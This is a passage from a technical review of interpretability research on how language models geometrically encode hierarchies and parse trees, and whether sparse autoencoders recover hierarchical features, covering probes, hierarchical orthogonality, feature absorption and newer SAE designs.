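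These tests cannot serve as independent controls. With only three numbers per point, almost any movement changes the values of nearly all the tests, whereas in the ancestor code, adding a branch vector changes only the reading for that branch.

Nor does this kind of separation require curvature. Kim and colleagues point out that hierarchy is not unique to hyperbolic geometry, and mention order embeddings, which represent "is more general than" by comparing coordinates. The ancestor code is one example: a word lies below another exactly when its code has a 1 everywhere the other's does. Two coordinates are enough if they need not be bits. Number the words from the root down, finishing each branch before starting the next, once taking the branches from left to right and once from right to left:

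| | chased | dog | the | cat | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left to right** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Right to left** | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

One word is an ancestor of another exactly when both of its numbers are smaller. "Dog" at (2, 4) is an ancestor of "the" at (3, 5), but neither an ancestor nor a descendant of "cat" at (4, 2). The same method works for any tree.

Straight lines can separate the subtrees in a flat plane too. If we place the words around a circle in left-to-right order, every subtree occupies an unbroken arc, and a single line separates that arc from the rest of the circle. Two dimensions are therefore enough for an accurate linear classifier for each branch of a hierarchy, so finding such classifiers is not evidence that the branches have independent directions.

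Word embeddings are a less artificial example. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other more often. They study word2vec, an early method that learns word vectors from such co-occurrences. They prove that, for a symmetrical binary hierarchy, the main directions of variation separate large branches first and smaller ones later. In a small taxonomy of organisms, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two can be chosen to separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same pattern in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

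Each of these directions is a contrast between two sibling branches, not an on-off feature for one of them. For the organisms, Nava and Wyart model the inner product of two words d edges apart as 1.967e^(−1.235d). By the four-point identity, the steps from a parent to two of its children are then 69 degrees apart, and two successive steps down the tree are 111 degrees apart. The branches are not perpendicular in this model, but the contrasts still separate plants from animals and birds from fish.

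## Are the branch directions measured in language models independent of one another?

The branch directions measured in language models are only partly independent. In trained models, the direction of a branch carries information about its grammatical relation or concept. But no measurement so far shows that all the branches of one tree are perpendicular to one another, and in word taxonomies some clearly aren't. The best-known right angle in taxonomies is between the vector for a parent concept and the step from that parent to its child. This is a much weaker condition than a Pythagorean embedding requires, and averaging word vectors can produce part of the effect.

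### Grammatical relations form clusters

A structural probe is trained without edge labels, so any match between its branch vectors and the labels can't come from the probe's training. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, looked for such a match in a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. They first fitted structural probes in 11 languages and got an average UUAS of 76.8, compared with 52.9 when they randomised the network's attention layers. Probes trained on ten of the languages scored 70.4 on the eleventh, so the languages largely share one tree geometry.

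Chi and colleagues then reduced the probe to 32 dimensions and computed B(h_head − h_dependent) for every edge. They plotted 100,000 of these branch vectors with t-SNE, a method that draws points in the plane while keeping near neighbours together. The vectors grouped mostly by relation, and edges with the same relation in different languages shared a cluster. In the randomised network, many clusters consisted of a single word, such as "for".

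The clusters are often finer than the labels. Adjectives before the noun are in a different cluster from adjectives after it. Definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives each have their own cluster, and definite articles at the start of a sentence have another. The two articles in "the dog chased a cat" therefore belong to different clusters, and so do the two in "the dog chased the cat", because the first one starts the sentence. In both sentences, the branches for the two articles can point in different directions even though their edges have the same label. But the adjectives in "the big brown dog" both come before the noun, so they belong to the same cluster.

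The plots cannot show whether the branches to "big" and "brown" are perpendicular, because t-SNE does not preserve angles. Chi and colleagues also judged the clusters only by eye. When they plotted the vectors along the two directions of greatest variance instead, they saw no significant trends.

### Reading the relation from the angle

The Polar Probe learns from relation labels as well as trees, so the angle of an edge's vector should indicate its relation. Diego-Simón and colleagues label a new edge by comparing its vector with the average vector for each relation. They choose the relation with the largest absolute cosine, and the cosine's sign shows which word is the head.

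On English web text, the probe found the correct edge, direction and label for 70.2% of edges in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. The probe did best at layer 16 in all three models. In Llama-2-7B, 128 dimensions worked best.

The raw activations score 80% at ranking same-relation pairs above different-relation pairs, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 95% for the Polar Probe. The Polar Probe scored 50%, which is chance, on a language model with random weights, so it cannot create the relations by itself. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the raw activations do well because they group words by part of speech. The structural probe may score lower because its training, which favours right angles between all the branches of a sentence, pushes apart branches that share a relation.

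If the branches of a repeated relation are fully collinear, the recovered tree can be wrong. One of the study's 100 test sentences is "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", which has two subjects, two objects and three articles. "Boy" and "car" are one edge apart, so their articles should be three edges apart. With a single direction for articles, those articles would be only 1 apart and would form a square with their nouns. The minimum spanning tree could then join the articles to each other.

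Exact distances set a limit on how alike branches with the same relation can be. Suppose a relation occurs m times in each of two sentences, and within each sentence its branches are perpendicular unit vectors. The sum of the branches in each sentence then has length √m. The average cosine between a branch from one sentence and a branch from the other is therefore at most

(√m · √m)/m² = 1/m

The limit is ½ with two subjects per sentence and ⅓ with three articles per sentence. Both are above 0, the target for different relations, so a probe could rank every pair from different sentences correctly while keeping all the branches within each sentence perpendicular.

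Diego-Simón and colleagues computed the 95% score on 10,000 edges pooled from the test sentences, so nearly all the pairs came from different sentences. The score therefore doesn't show how the probe handles a relation that repeats within a sentence. In their nested sentences, the probe identified relations reliably both inside and outside the main clause, and the words of the main clause kept almost the same layout when a relative clause was added. But they didn't report the cosine between two branches with the same relation in the same sentence.

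### Hierarchical orthogonality

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a geometry for taxonomies such as WordNet's, based on how concept vectors should behave.

Nava and Wyart summarise the argument. Adding a concept's vector to a model's representation should make the model more likely to express that concept, without affecting unrelated ones. Steering from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal but not the probability that it is an animal. The inner product with the vector for "animal" measures how strongly a representation expresses "animal". A step that only makes "animal" more specific should leave this inner product unchanged, so

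(ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) · ℓ_animal = 0

This condition is hierarchical orthogonality. If it holds between a concept and all its ancestors, then successive steps down the tree are perpendicular too. Write a, b and o for the vectors of "animal", "bird" and "owl". The condition gives a·b = a·o = |a|² and b·o = |b|², so

(b − a)·(o − b) = b·o − |b|² − a·o + a·b = 0

The condition does not constrain steps in different branches, so the step from "bird" to "owl" could be parallel to the step from "fish" to "trout". In a Pythagorean embedding, those two steps must be perpendicular.

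Park and colleagues tested the idea on unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next word. They first whitened the vectors with a linear map that gives the vocabulary equal variance in every direction. Like a structural probe, whitening changes angles, but it uses no information about the tree. For each WordNet concept, they took 70% of the words at or below it and found a direction along which these words have a large average relative to their variance. If that variance is the same in every direction, the resulting concept vector is the average of these words' vectors.

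One test is to compute the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from that parent to its child. When Nava and Wyart repeated this test on Gemma 2B, the cosines were concentrated near zero for true parents but well away from zero for randomly chosen ones.

### Far fewer dimensions than a Pythagorean tree

Park and colleagues also expect sibling concepts to form a simplex, a set of points that are all equally far apart, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, work out how many dimensions the two conditions need together. For a tree in which every internal node has b children and every leaf is L edges below the root, they prove that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

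d ≥ L + b − 1

The children of a parent at depth L − 1, just above the leaves, must satisfy one equation for the parent and one for each of its ancestors, L equations in all. Each equation removes one dimension, leaving d − L. A regular simplex with b corners needs b − 1 dimensions, so d must be at least L + b − 1.

The count assumes that the root has a nonzero vector. If that vector is zero, as in the dictionary that Nguyen and colleagues build, the root's equation holds automatically and the bound falls to L + b − 2.

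One of their artificial trees has three children per node, seven levels below the root, and 3,280 nodes in total. The two conditions require at least 9 dimensions, or 8 with the root at zero, whereas an exact Pythagorean embedding needs 3,279. Nine dimensions are enough for the two conditions because each simplex can lie around its parent in directions perpendicular to the path above, and different subtrees can reuse the same directions. For a complete binary tree with 19 levels below the root, the two conditions require 20 dimensions and an exact Pythagorean embedding needs 1,048,574.

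Using fewer dimensions in this way distorts the tree distances. If each step has length 1 and the three children form a simplex centred on their parent, the steps to them are 120 degrees apart. The squared distance between siblings is then 3, but their distance in the tree is 2. With two children, the steps point in opposite directions and the squared distance is 4. Hierarchical orthogonality in a network would therefore not be evidence that squared distances match the tree.

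### Parents and children in 44 models

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured these angles in 25 vision models and 19 language models. They took concepts from ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled images, and represented each by the average of its members after whitening. They used WordNet to identify each concept's parent and siblings. The table gives the average cosines, along with a control in which an unrelated concept replaces the parent.

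| Reference concept | Child and reference | Step to child and reference | Steps to two siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Unrelated concept | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |

The step from parent to child is, on average, perpendicular to the parent, and Shang and colleagues found this pattern at every layer. Unrelated concepts, used as a control, do not give this result. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the step from one to the other makes an angle of 135 degrees with the first, a cosine of −0.71.

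However, the steps to two siblings are about 107 degrees apart, so sibling branches are not perpendicular. The cosine of 0.72 between parent and child also fits poorly with equal steps from a single root. In a Pythagorean embedding with equal steps and the root at zero, a parent at depth k and its child have a cosine of √(k/(k + 1)), which is 0.71 at depth 1 but 0.91 at depth 5. Many WordNet concepts are far below the root, so equal steps would usually give a cosine higher than 0.72.

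The directions between concepts are nevertheless similar across models. After Shang and colleagues aligned pairs of models with a rotation or reflection, the displacement between two concepts in one language model had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the corresponding displacement in another. The average was 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. So a direction can recur in many models without being perpendicular to the directions of sibling branches.

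### Word co-occurrence as a rival explanation

Nava and Wyart offer an explanation that doesn't depend on how a model uses the concepts. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate frequencies. Their measure of co-occurrence is

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M* is positive when two words appear together more often than chance would predict. Training word2vec makes the inner product of each pair of word vectors approximately equal to M*. If M* depends only on the distance between two words in WordNet, the taxonomy determines the geometry of the word vectors.

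In a symmetrical binary tree, swapping the two subtrees below any node leaves all distances unchanged. The main directions of variation can therefore be chosen so that each either depends only on depth or contrasts the two subtrees below one node. If M* falls as distance grows, the strongest contrast for a large subtree has at least as much variance as the strongest contrast for a smaller one, so broad splits come before fine ones.

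To test this, Nava and Wyart computed co-occurrences from English Wikipedia and built word2vec-style vectors with 2,048 dimensions. They sampled binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words, and compared the leading directions of each tree's word vectors with the predicted ones. The directions matched much better than they did for shuffled words, both in the word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. The match was also better than a stricter baseline that shuffled words only within each tree.

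The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but still above the baselines. Each input in these tests was a single word with no surrounding sentence. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that their theory applies directly to word2vec and does not yet cover how transformers train or use context.

The fitted curve for the inner product of two words d edges apart, 1.967e^(−1.235d), is far from what a Pythagorean embedding would give. The squared distance between the words is twice the difference between the curve's values at 0 and at d.

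| Tree distance | Inner product | Squared distance | Relative to one edge | Pythagorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 2.79 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 3.60 | 1.29 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.84 | 1.38 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 1.40 | 4 |

Squared distance levels off at 3.93, so words three edges apart are almost as far apart as unrelated words. Words that share an edge are still clearly closer than the rest, so a minimum spanning tree built from these distances would recover the tree exactly. The formula has the same form as White and colleagues' RBF kernel, with tree distance in place of the probe's squared distance.

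The order of the splits cannot distinguish this geometry from a Pythagorean one. Nava and Wyart's proof of the coarse-to-fine order holds for any inner product that decreases with tree distance, and a Pythagorean embedding with a suitable origin has such an inner product. The two geometries do differ in the relative variances of the splits. In Nava and Wyart's seven-word taxonomy of organisms, the leading contrast, between plants and animals, has 1.5 times the variance of each finer split under the fitted curve, but 3.7 times in a Pythagorean embedding. Comparing variances would therefore be a sharper test than comparing directions.

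Co-occurrence counts alone cannot explain parse trees, because each pair of words has a single count, but the same two words can be one edge apart in one sentence and four in another.

### How averaging can produce a right angle

Nava and Wyart also applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors built from the fitted curve. The cosines between each parent vector and the steps to its children again concentrated near zero. They conclude that co-occurrence is enough to produce hierarchical orthogonality, without a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

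Yet the word vectors in this model are not hierarchically orthogonal. The step from "animal" to "bird" makes an angle of 127 degrees with the vector for "animal". The angle is 90 degrees only when the vector for "animal" is an average over animals.

For example, a parent with four children and no deeper descendants can be represented either by its own word or by the average of all five words.

| Vectors | Child and parent | Step to child and parent | Steps to two siblings |
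|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve, parent's own word | 0.29 | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| Fitted curve, average of five words | 0.53 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Perpendicular words, average of five words | 0.45 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| Pythagorean embedding, parent one edge from the root | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The third row uses five perpendicular unit vectors as the children, and they encode no taxonomy. Each child's inner product with the average is 1/5, which is also the squared length of the average, so the step from the average to each child is exactly perpendicular to the average.

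Park and colleagues' estimator draws a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. With plain averages of perpendicular word vectors, the cosine would be about −0.24 for a child that contains half of its parent's words, and −0.10 for one that contains a tenth. A randomly chosen parent usually gives a more negative value, so it is a weak control. A better control keeps the taxonomy but assigns the word vectors to words at random. Nava and Wyart ran this control too, and true hierarchies still gave cosines closer to zero, so averaging does not explain the whole result.

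Nguyen and colleagues report hierarchical orthogonality in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They set each concept above the leaves to the average of its children. The differences between the children and their average always sum to zero, so the inner products of those differences with the parent also sum to zero, whatever the vectors are. The averaging therefore produces some of the orthogonality they observed.

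The same may be true of Shang and colleagues' result. If parent and child concepts share many members, averaging would account for part of the right angle and part of the negative cosine between siblings. A parent at the exact centre of four equally distant children would give a sibling cosine of −0.33, close to the measured −0.30. If parents and children have separate members, the right angle is a finding about the models rather than a result of averaging.

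The angle between sibling branches therefore depends on whether "animal" means the word or the average animal. Under the fitted curve, the angle is 69 degrees for the word and 106 degrees for the average, so the branches are not perpendicular in either case.

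## Do sparse autoencoders recover a hierarchy as separate features?

Standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often fail to recover a hierarchy as separate features, even when the network stores each branch in its own direction. Their training penalises active features, so if a specific concept never occurs without a general one, using one feature for the pair incurs a smaller penalty than using two. Redesigned SAEs reduce this problem, and very large dictionaries may also reduce it. But an SAE can produce a feature for every subtree even when the tree is laid out in only two dimensions, so finding such features doesn't show that the branches have independent directions.

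### Why one feature is cheaper than two

Let p be a unit vector for "dog" and c a perpendicular unit vector for the step from "dog" to "labrador". A network that uses the ancestor code represents labradors as p + c and other dogs as p. An SAE can reconstruct both exactly with either of two dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Total weight, other dogs | Total weight, labradors | Active features, labradors |
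|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The dictionaries are the same size and neither has any reconstruction error, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty. The second has a lower penalty, whether it applies to the total weight or to the number of active features. But its "dog" feature doesn't activate on labradors because the labrador feature also represents "dog", a problem called feature absorption.

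Absorption is possible here because labradors are always dogs. If c could occur without p, the second dictionary would have to reconstruct c as the merged feature minus p, and most SAEs don't allow negative weights. Hierarchical orthogonality in the network puts p and c at a right angle, but this doesn't prevent absorption. If their cosine is ρ, the merged feature needs a weight of √(2 + 2ρ), which is less than 2 unless the two directions are identical.

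The same reduction applies to a whole tree. A dictionary with one feature for each node except the root is the same size as the ancestor code, which has one feature per branch. A node at depth k is the sum of k perpendicular unit steps, so its weight is k with branch features and √k with its own feature. For the five words of "the dog chased a cat", the total weight falls from 6 to 4.83 and the number of active features from 6 to 4. For a leaf 19 levels deep, the weight falls from 19 to 4.36 and the number of active features from 19 to 1.

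With node features, the activations no longer show which node lies below which. Only the angles between the dictionary's directions still reflect the tree, since nodes with a deep common ancestor have similar directions.

Absorption is especially advantageous when strengths are fixed. If "dog" has strength a and the labrador step has strength b, each varying independently between 1 and 2, no single direction fits every labrador. An SAE can still replace c with (p + 2c)/√5, which lets it lower the weight on p from a to a − b/2. The total weight falls from a + b to about a + 0.62b, but the "dog" feature stays active on nearly all labradors, so there are still two active features. Partial absorption therefore still reduces a penalty on total weight, but it doesn't help meet a limit on the number of active features. Many current SAEs use such a limit, including top-k SAEs, which keep the k largest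 weights for each input and set the rest to zero.

It is unclear which case is more realistic. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data, can generate both. By default, a child feature's strength doesn't depend on its parent's. An optional setting scales the child's strength with the parent's, on the grounds that a feature for a dog breed should fire more strongly when the "dog" feature does. The ratio of the two strengths then varies less, so merging the features adds less reconstruction error.

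### Evidence for absorption

Chanin and colleagues named absorption in 2024. Their example, as Dorrell (2026) recounts in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, was a feature for words starting with S that did not fire on "short", which had its own feature. Researchers already knew of a related problem called feature splitting. For example, a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE had separate features for its digits and its letters. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define both problems in terms of sets. In splitting, several specific features with little overlap together replace the general one, while in absorption the general feature remains but fails to fire on part of a specific concept.

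The usual test still uses the first letters of words, because the right answer is known for every word. In the procedure described in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), researchers train a linear probe to detect a letter, select the SAE features that best predict it, and count the words on which those features fail. They treat a letter as split if adding another feature raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

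In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained top-k SAEs of different sizes on embeddings from a Gemini model that turns a whole text into one vector. They measured how often each feature fired on texts starting with particular letters.

| SAE size | Feature | "ab" (%) | "ah" (%) | "ap" (%) | "as" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 96.2 | 100 | 87.7 | 99.3 |
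| 2,048 | "a" | 23.6 | 100 | 33.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 87.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0.3 | 0 | 88.7 | 0 |
| 2,048 | "as" | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0 | 78.3 |

In the larger SAE, the "a" feature does not activate on most texts that have a more specific feature, but it still activates on every "ah" text, for which the table has no more specific feature. The specific features also contain some of the general direction. Using a much larger SAE's features as a reference, Peng and colleagues write the "ab" direction as 0.85 times the reference "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the reference "a" direction. In the merged labrador feature, the general and specific directions each have a weight of 0.71.

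### What an optimal dictionary looks like

Dorrell derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet when the penalty is on total weight. One is that no feature may fire only when another feature fires. A labrador feature breaks this rule if the dictionary also has a complete "dog" feature. Whenever the labrador feature fires, the "dog" feature also has positive weight, so tilting the labrador direction towards "dog" reduces that weight and lowers the total. Splitting and absorption both remove the violation by making the features mutually exclusive. In Dorrell's account, absorption is splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others".

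Dorrell tested the rule on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and found no violations among 3,700 features, or about 14 million ordered pairs. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia or computer code instead of the English web text it was trained on, and these violations tended to be hierarchical. For example, on French text, a feature for French loanwords was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. The objective therefore predicts that nested features will be absent on the training data, whether or not the network represents a hierarchy.

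Under this penalty, a wider dictionary doesn't help recover the ancestor code. If an input uses two features with different directions, a new feature in the input's own direction reconstructs it with less total weight. With no limit on size, an optimal dictionary can have a separate feature for every direction in which the data lie, so that each input uses a single feature instead of one for each ancestor.

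A penalty on the number of active features can also have the reverse effect and eliminate the specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, that are active at once. Suppose each is a shared "fruit" direction plus its own perpendicular remainder of length α. Coding them separately takes k features, which cost λk at a price of λ each. A single "fruit" feature costs λ but leaves a squared error of kα². The single feature is cheaper when

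λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for two active concepts and approaches α² for many. With only one active concept, the shared feature is never favored. Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, although here the child features disappear and only the parent remains.

### Can a larger dictionary bring the parent back?

Peng and colleagues predict that sparse autoencoders can recover a hierarchy as separate features, which seems to contradict Dorrell's result for wide dictionaries. They assume that a model's vectors are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and they limit the number of active features instead of penalising total weight. In their hierarchical theorem, exactly one of a parent's two children is active whenever the parent is, and the strengths of parent and child cover the full range of combinations. Under these assumptions, a near-optimal dictionary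 that is large enough has features for both the parent and its children that fire on almost exactly the right inputs.

They tested this on the Gemini model and one other embedding model, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. They measured recovery on three hierarchies: letter prefixes, cities and biological species. At every level of each hierarchy, average recovery was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features. For the letter "a", recovery of the parent first fell as the SAE grew and then rose again. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest ones. Too tight a limit on active features may therefore have caused much of the splitting. The largest Gemini SAE contained 114,762 parent–child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

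These results show that absorption isn't inevitable, but they don't refute Dorrell's, because the two theories assume different penalties. The guarantee also doesn't cover an exact Pythagorean embedding, where all branches have length 1 and so the strengths of parent and child never vary. In that case, node features would rebuild each point with only one active feature, so a limit on active features would favour them too.

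The theorem also guarantees only when features fire, not which way they point. If a child is active only when its parent is, then for any μ ≥ 0

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + μz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − μa_p)

where a_p and a_c are the parent's and child's directions and z_p and z_c their strengths. Both sides use the same two features on the same inputs, but the child's direction is different. A top-k SAE could therefore identify every dog and every labrador correctly while the angle between its two directions was almost arbitrary. One can't read the network's own angles from such a dictionary without further assumptions.

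### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

Several newer designs are meant to keep the parent feature active. The Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann et al., 2025) divides its dictionary into nested groups and trains the first group to reconstruct the input alone, then the first two together, and so on. In the labrador example, suppose the first group contains only p. If p fires on a labrador, the first group leaves a squared error of 1, since it lacks c. If p doesn't fire because a later feature has absorbed it, the error is 2. Complete absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and reduces the weight by 0.59, so it lowers the total loss only if the penalty λ exceeds about 1.7.

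This approach assumes that general concepts explain more of the data than specific ones. It makes no assumption about angles, but it can distort them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025) tested SAEs on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. Two flat SAEs merged children with their parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept children and parents separate but gave siblings negatively correlated directions, probably because of averaging. If a parent always occurs with one of three equally common children, the best single feature for the first group is the parent plus the average child. The later features then supply each child's difference from that average. If the original children were perpendicular, any two of these differences have a cosine of −½.

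Costa and colleagues propose a different design, MP-SAE, based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit. It picks the feature that best matches the input, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just chosen. This suits hierarchies with what they call conditional orthogonality, where features at different levels are perpendicular but features at the same level need not be. On the artificial tree, MP-SAE was the only SAE that recovered the correct angles both within and between levels, although it too failed when siblings overlapped strongly.

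On image models, the features in MP-SAE dictionaries overlapped more overall than those in flat dictionaries, but the MP-SAE features that were active together were closer to perpendicular.

Matching pursuit doesn't prevent absorption, though. Given the input p + c and a dictionary that contains p, c and the merged feature, the inner products at the first step are 1, 1 and 1.41, so the algorithm picks the merged feature and stops. When Cao and colleagues tested MP-SAE on GPT-2 small, it reconstructed the activations better than any other design but had more absorption and splitting than a flat top-k SAE.

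The other two designs let a specific feature fire only when its parent does. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) bases its design, the H-SAE, on hierarchical orthogonality. A top-level SAE finds general concepts. Each of its features has an "expert", a small second SAE with 16 or 64 specific features. The expert runs only when the general feature is active, and it contributes at most one specific feature. The reconstruction is the general direction plus the specific one, as in "corgi" = "dog" + "corgi, given dog".

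They trained the H-SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of the language model Gemma 2-2B. With 64 specific features per expert, it reconstructed activations as well as a flat SAE that needed four times the computation. It also had less absorption on the first-letter test, and absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. In another test, they translated 1,000 English sentences into three languages and compared the eight strongest features at the last token. Averaged over the six language pairs, two versions of a sentence had 4.1 of the eight features in common in the H-SAE and 3.4 in the flat SAE.

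The H-SAE's success isn't evidence for the geometry that inspired it, because nothing in the design makes an expert's output perpendicular to its parent. A Pythagorean embedding would also need the 16 sibling features to be perpendicular to each other, but the H-SAE puts them in a four-dimensional subspace, where some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.45 in absolute value.

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE can have more than two levels. It assigns each feature a parent and lets the feature fire only when its parent does. It also uses a nested loss like Matryoshka's, and during training it periodically moves unused features to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. A labrador feature placed under "dog" can't stop "dog" from firing, because it could then no longer fire itself. A labrador feature attached to the artificial root could stop "dog" from firing, but the nested loss discourages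 this.

Cao and colleagues argue that firing together isn't enough to make two features parent and child. One feature in their study fired on 20% of all tokens with no discernible meaning, so it appeared to be the parent of many others. Another fired on time words such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", which made a politics feature look like its child. They therefore also require both features to be among the five whose directions best match a linear probe trained for the child concept.

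In the main comparison, every SAE had 24,576 features and used activations from layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had clearly less absorption and splitting than the flat SAE at every sparsity level, and differed little from each other. Tree SAEs found many more pairs that met both conditions, and features with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time. The comparison of pairs somewhat favours the Tree SAE because its training pushes features towards the second condition, though some of its pairs still fail.

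Near-right angles between parent and child features are weak evidence of a hierarchy, because we would expect them even without one. For pairs in which the child never fired without the parent, the average absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a flat one. Random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average 0.029.

### Dictionaries that match nothing

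Theories of optimal dictionaries also assume that training finds the optimum. Plascencia (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using artificial data in which 256 features have random directions in a 64-dimensional space. The features form 128 pairs, and in a chosen fraction of the pairs, one feature (the child) can fire only when the other (its parent) does. For a single nested pair, the optimal dictionary under a penalty on total weight is known to be the merged one in the labrador table. The experiment was meant to map where SAEs recover the true features and where they merge them.

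In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all 256 features and none learned a merged feature. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with 12 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained. The median true feature's best match had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery. Training for twice as long changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 runs, which used a more common training method and covered the full range of settings, also produced no SAE that recovered every feature or learned a merged one.

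Nesting can't be the cause, since the SAEs failed just as badly when no pairs were nested. Interference probably contributes. With about eight features active at strengths between 1 and 2, reading along the direction of an inactive feature gives an error with a standard deviation of about 0.54, which is large compared with a true signal of 1. A trained encoder can do somewhat better than this simple readout. The result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input almost perfectly while recovering almost none of the true features. Plascencia used a basic SAE, so other designs might succeed on this data.

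### Separate features from a curved layout

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that don't form single directions. In the language model Llama 3.1-8B, for example, temperatures and days of the week lie along curves, and moving an activation along a curve changes the model's output smoothly. An SAE can represent a curve with a small, fixed group of features that together span the space it lies in, or it can tile the curve, with each feature responding to one stretch.

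They tested this on artificial curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions, using SAEs with 512 features. Capture worked best with about four active features per input. With far more, the SAE spread each shape over many redundant features, which they call dilution. They report that SAEs generally mix capture and tiling, so the shape is rarely visible in any single feature.

A tree in a hyperbolic or flat plane could lead to the same outcomes. For example, if a network placed the nodes around a circle, an SAE could have a separate, correctly labelled feature for each subtree's arc, even though the network used only two dimensions. This error is the opposite of absorption, in which the SAE fails to find independent directions that the network has.

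### Words in syntactic positions

For syntax, Zhang and McCoy compared SAE features with known concepts, each a word in a particular position, such as "actor" as the subject of "the actor will see the chef". They scored each feature by the probability that it responds more strongly to a sentence containing its concept than to one without it, where chance is 50%. The table compares ordinary top-k SAEs with the dictionaries Zhang and McCoy built from fitted bindings.

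| Model | Variance explained, top-k (%) | Feature score, top-k (%) | Variance explained, bindings (%) | Feature score, bindings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98.0 | 72.5 | 92.9 | 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 98.9 | 92.6 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.9 | 80.8 | 91.6 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 94.1 | 99.3 | 94.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 98.4 | 94.0 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 99.9 |

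In ModernBERT, the top-k SAE reconstructs the vectors better than the bindings do, but its features match the concepts much less well. SAEs that Zhang and McCoy trained with the correct labels scored between 97% and 100%, so an autoencoder can hold these concepts as separate features, although ordinary training doesn't always find them.

With 77 possible subjects, there are about 76 sentences with a different subject for each sentence with "actor" as subject. Even at a score of 94%, four or five of those 76 would typically get a stronger response than the "actor" sentence. Because every sentence has the same three roles, the experiment also can't show whether SAEs recover the branches of a parse.

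### Comparing SAE features with a probe's branches

A direct test would compare an SAE with a structural probe trained on the same layer. The SAE approximates an activation h as a fixed offset plus a sum of its directions D₁, D₂, … with weights z₁, z₂, …. Applying the probe's matrix B to the difference between a dependent i and its head j gives

B(hᵢ − hⱼ) ≈ Σₖ (zₖ(i) − zₖ(j)) BDₖ

The left side is the branch vector from head to dependent, and the right side shows which SAE features produce it. If the probed geometry is an exact tree with its root at zero, the expected results differ depending on whether the features represent branches or nodes.

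| Prediction for a word at depth k | Branch features | Node features |
|---|---|---|
| Features that change between head and dependent | 1 | 2, or 1 if the head is the root |
| Cosine between the feature's BD and the word's branch | 1 | 1/√k |
| Words on which the feature fires | The word and everything below it | The word alone |

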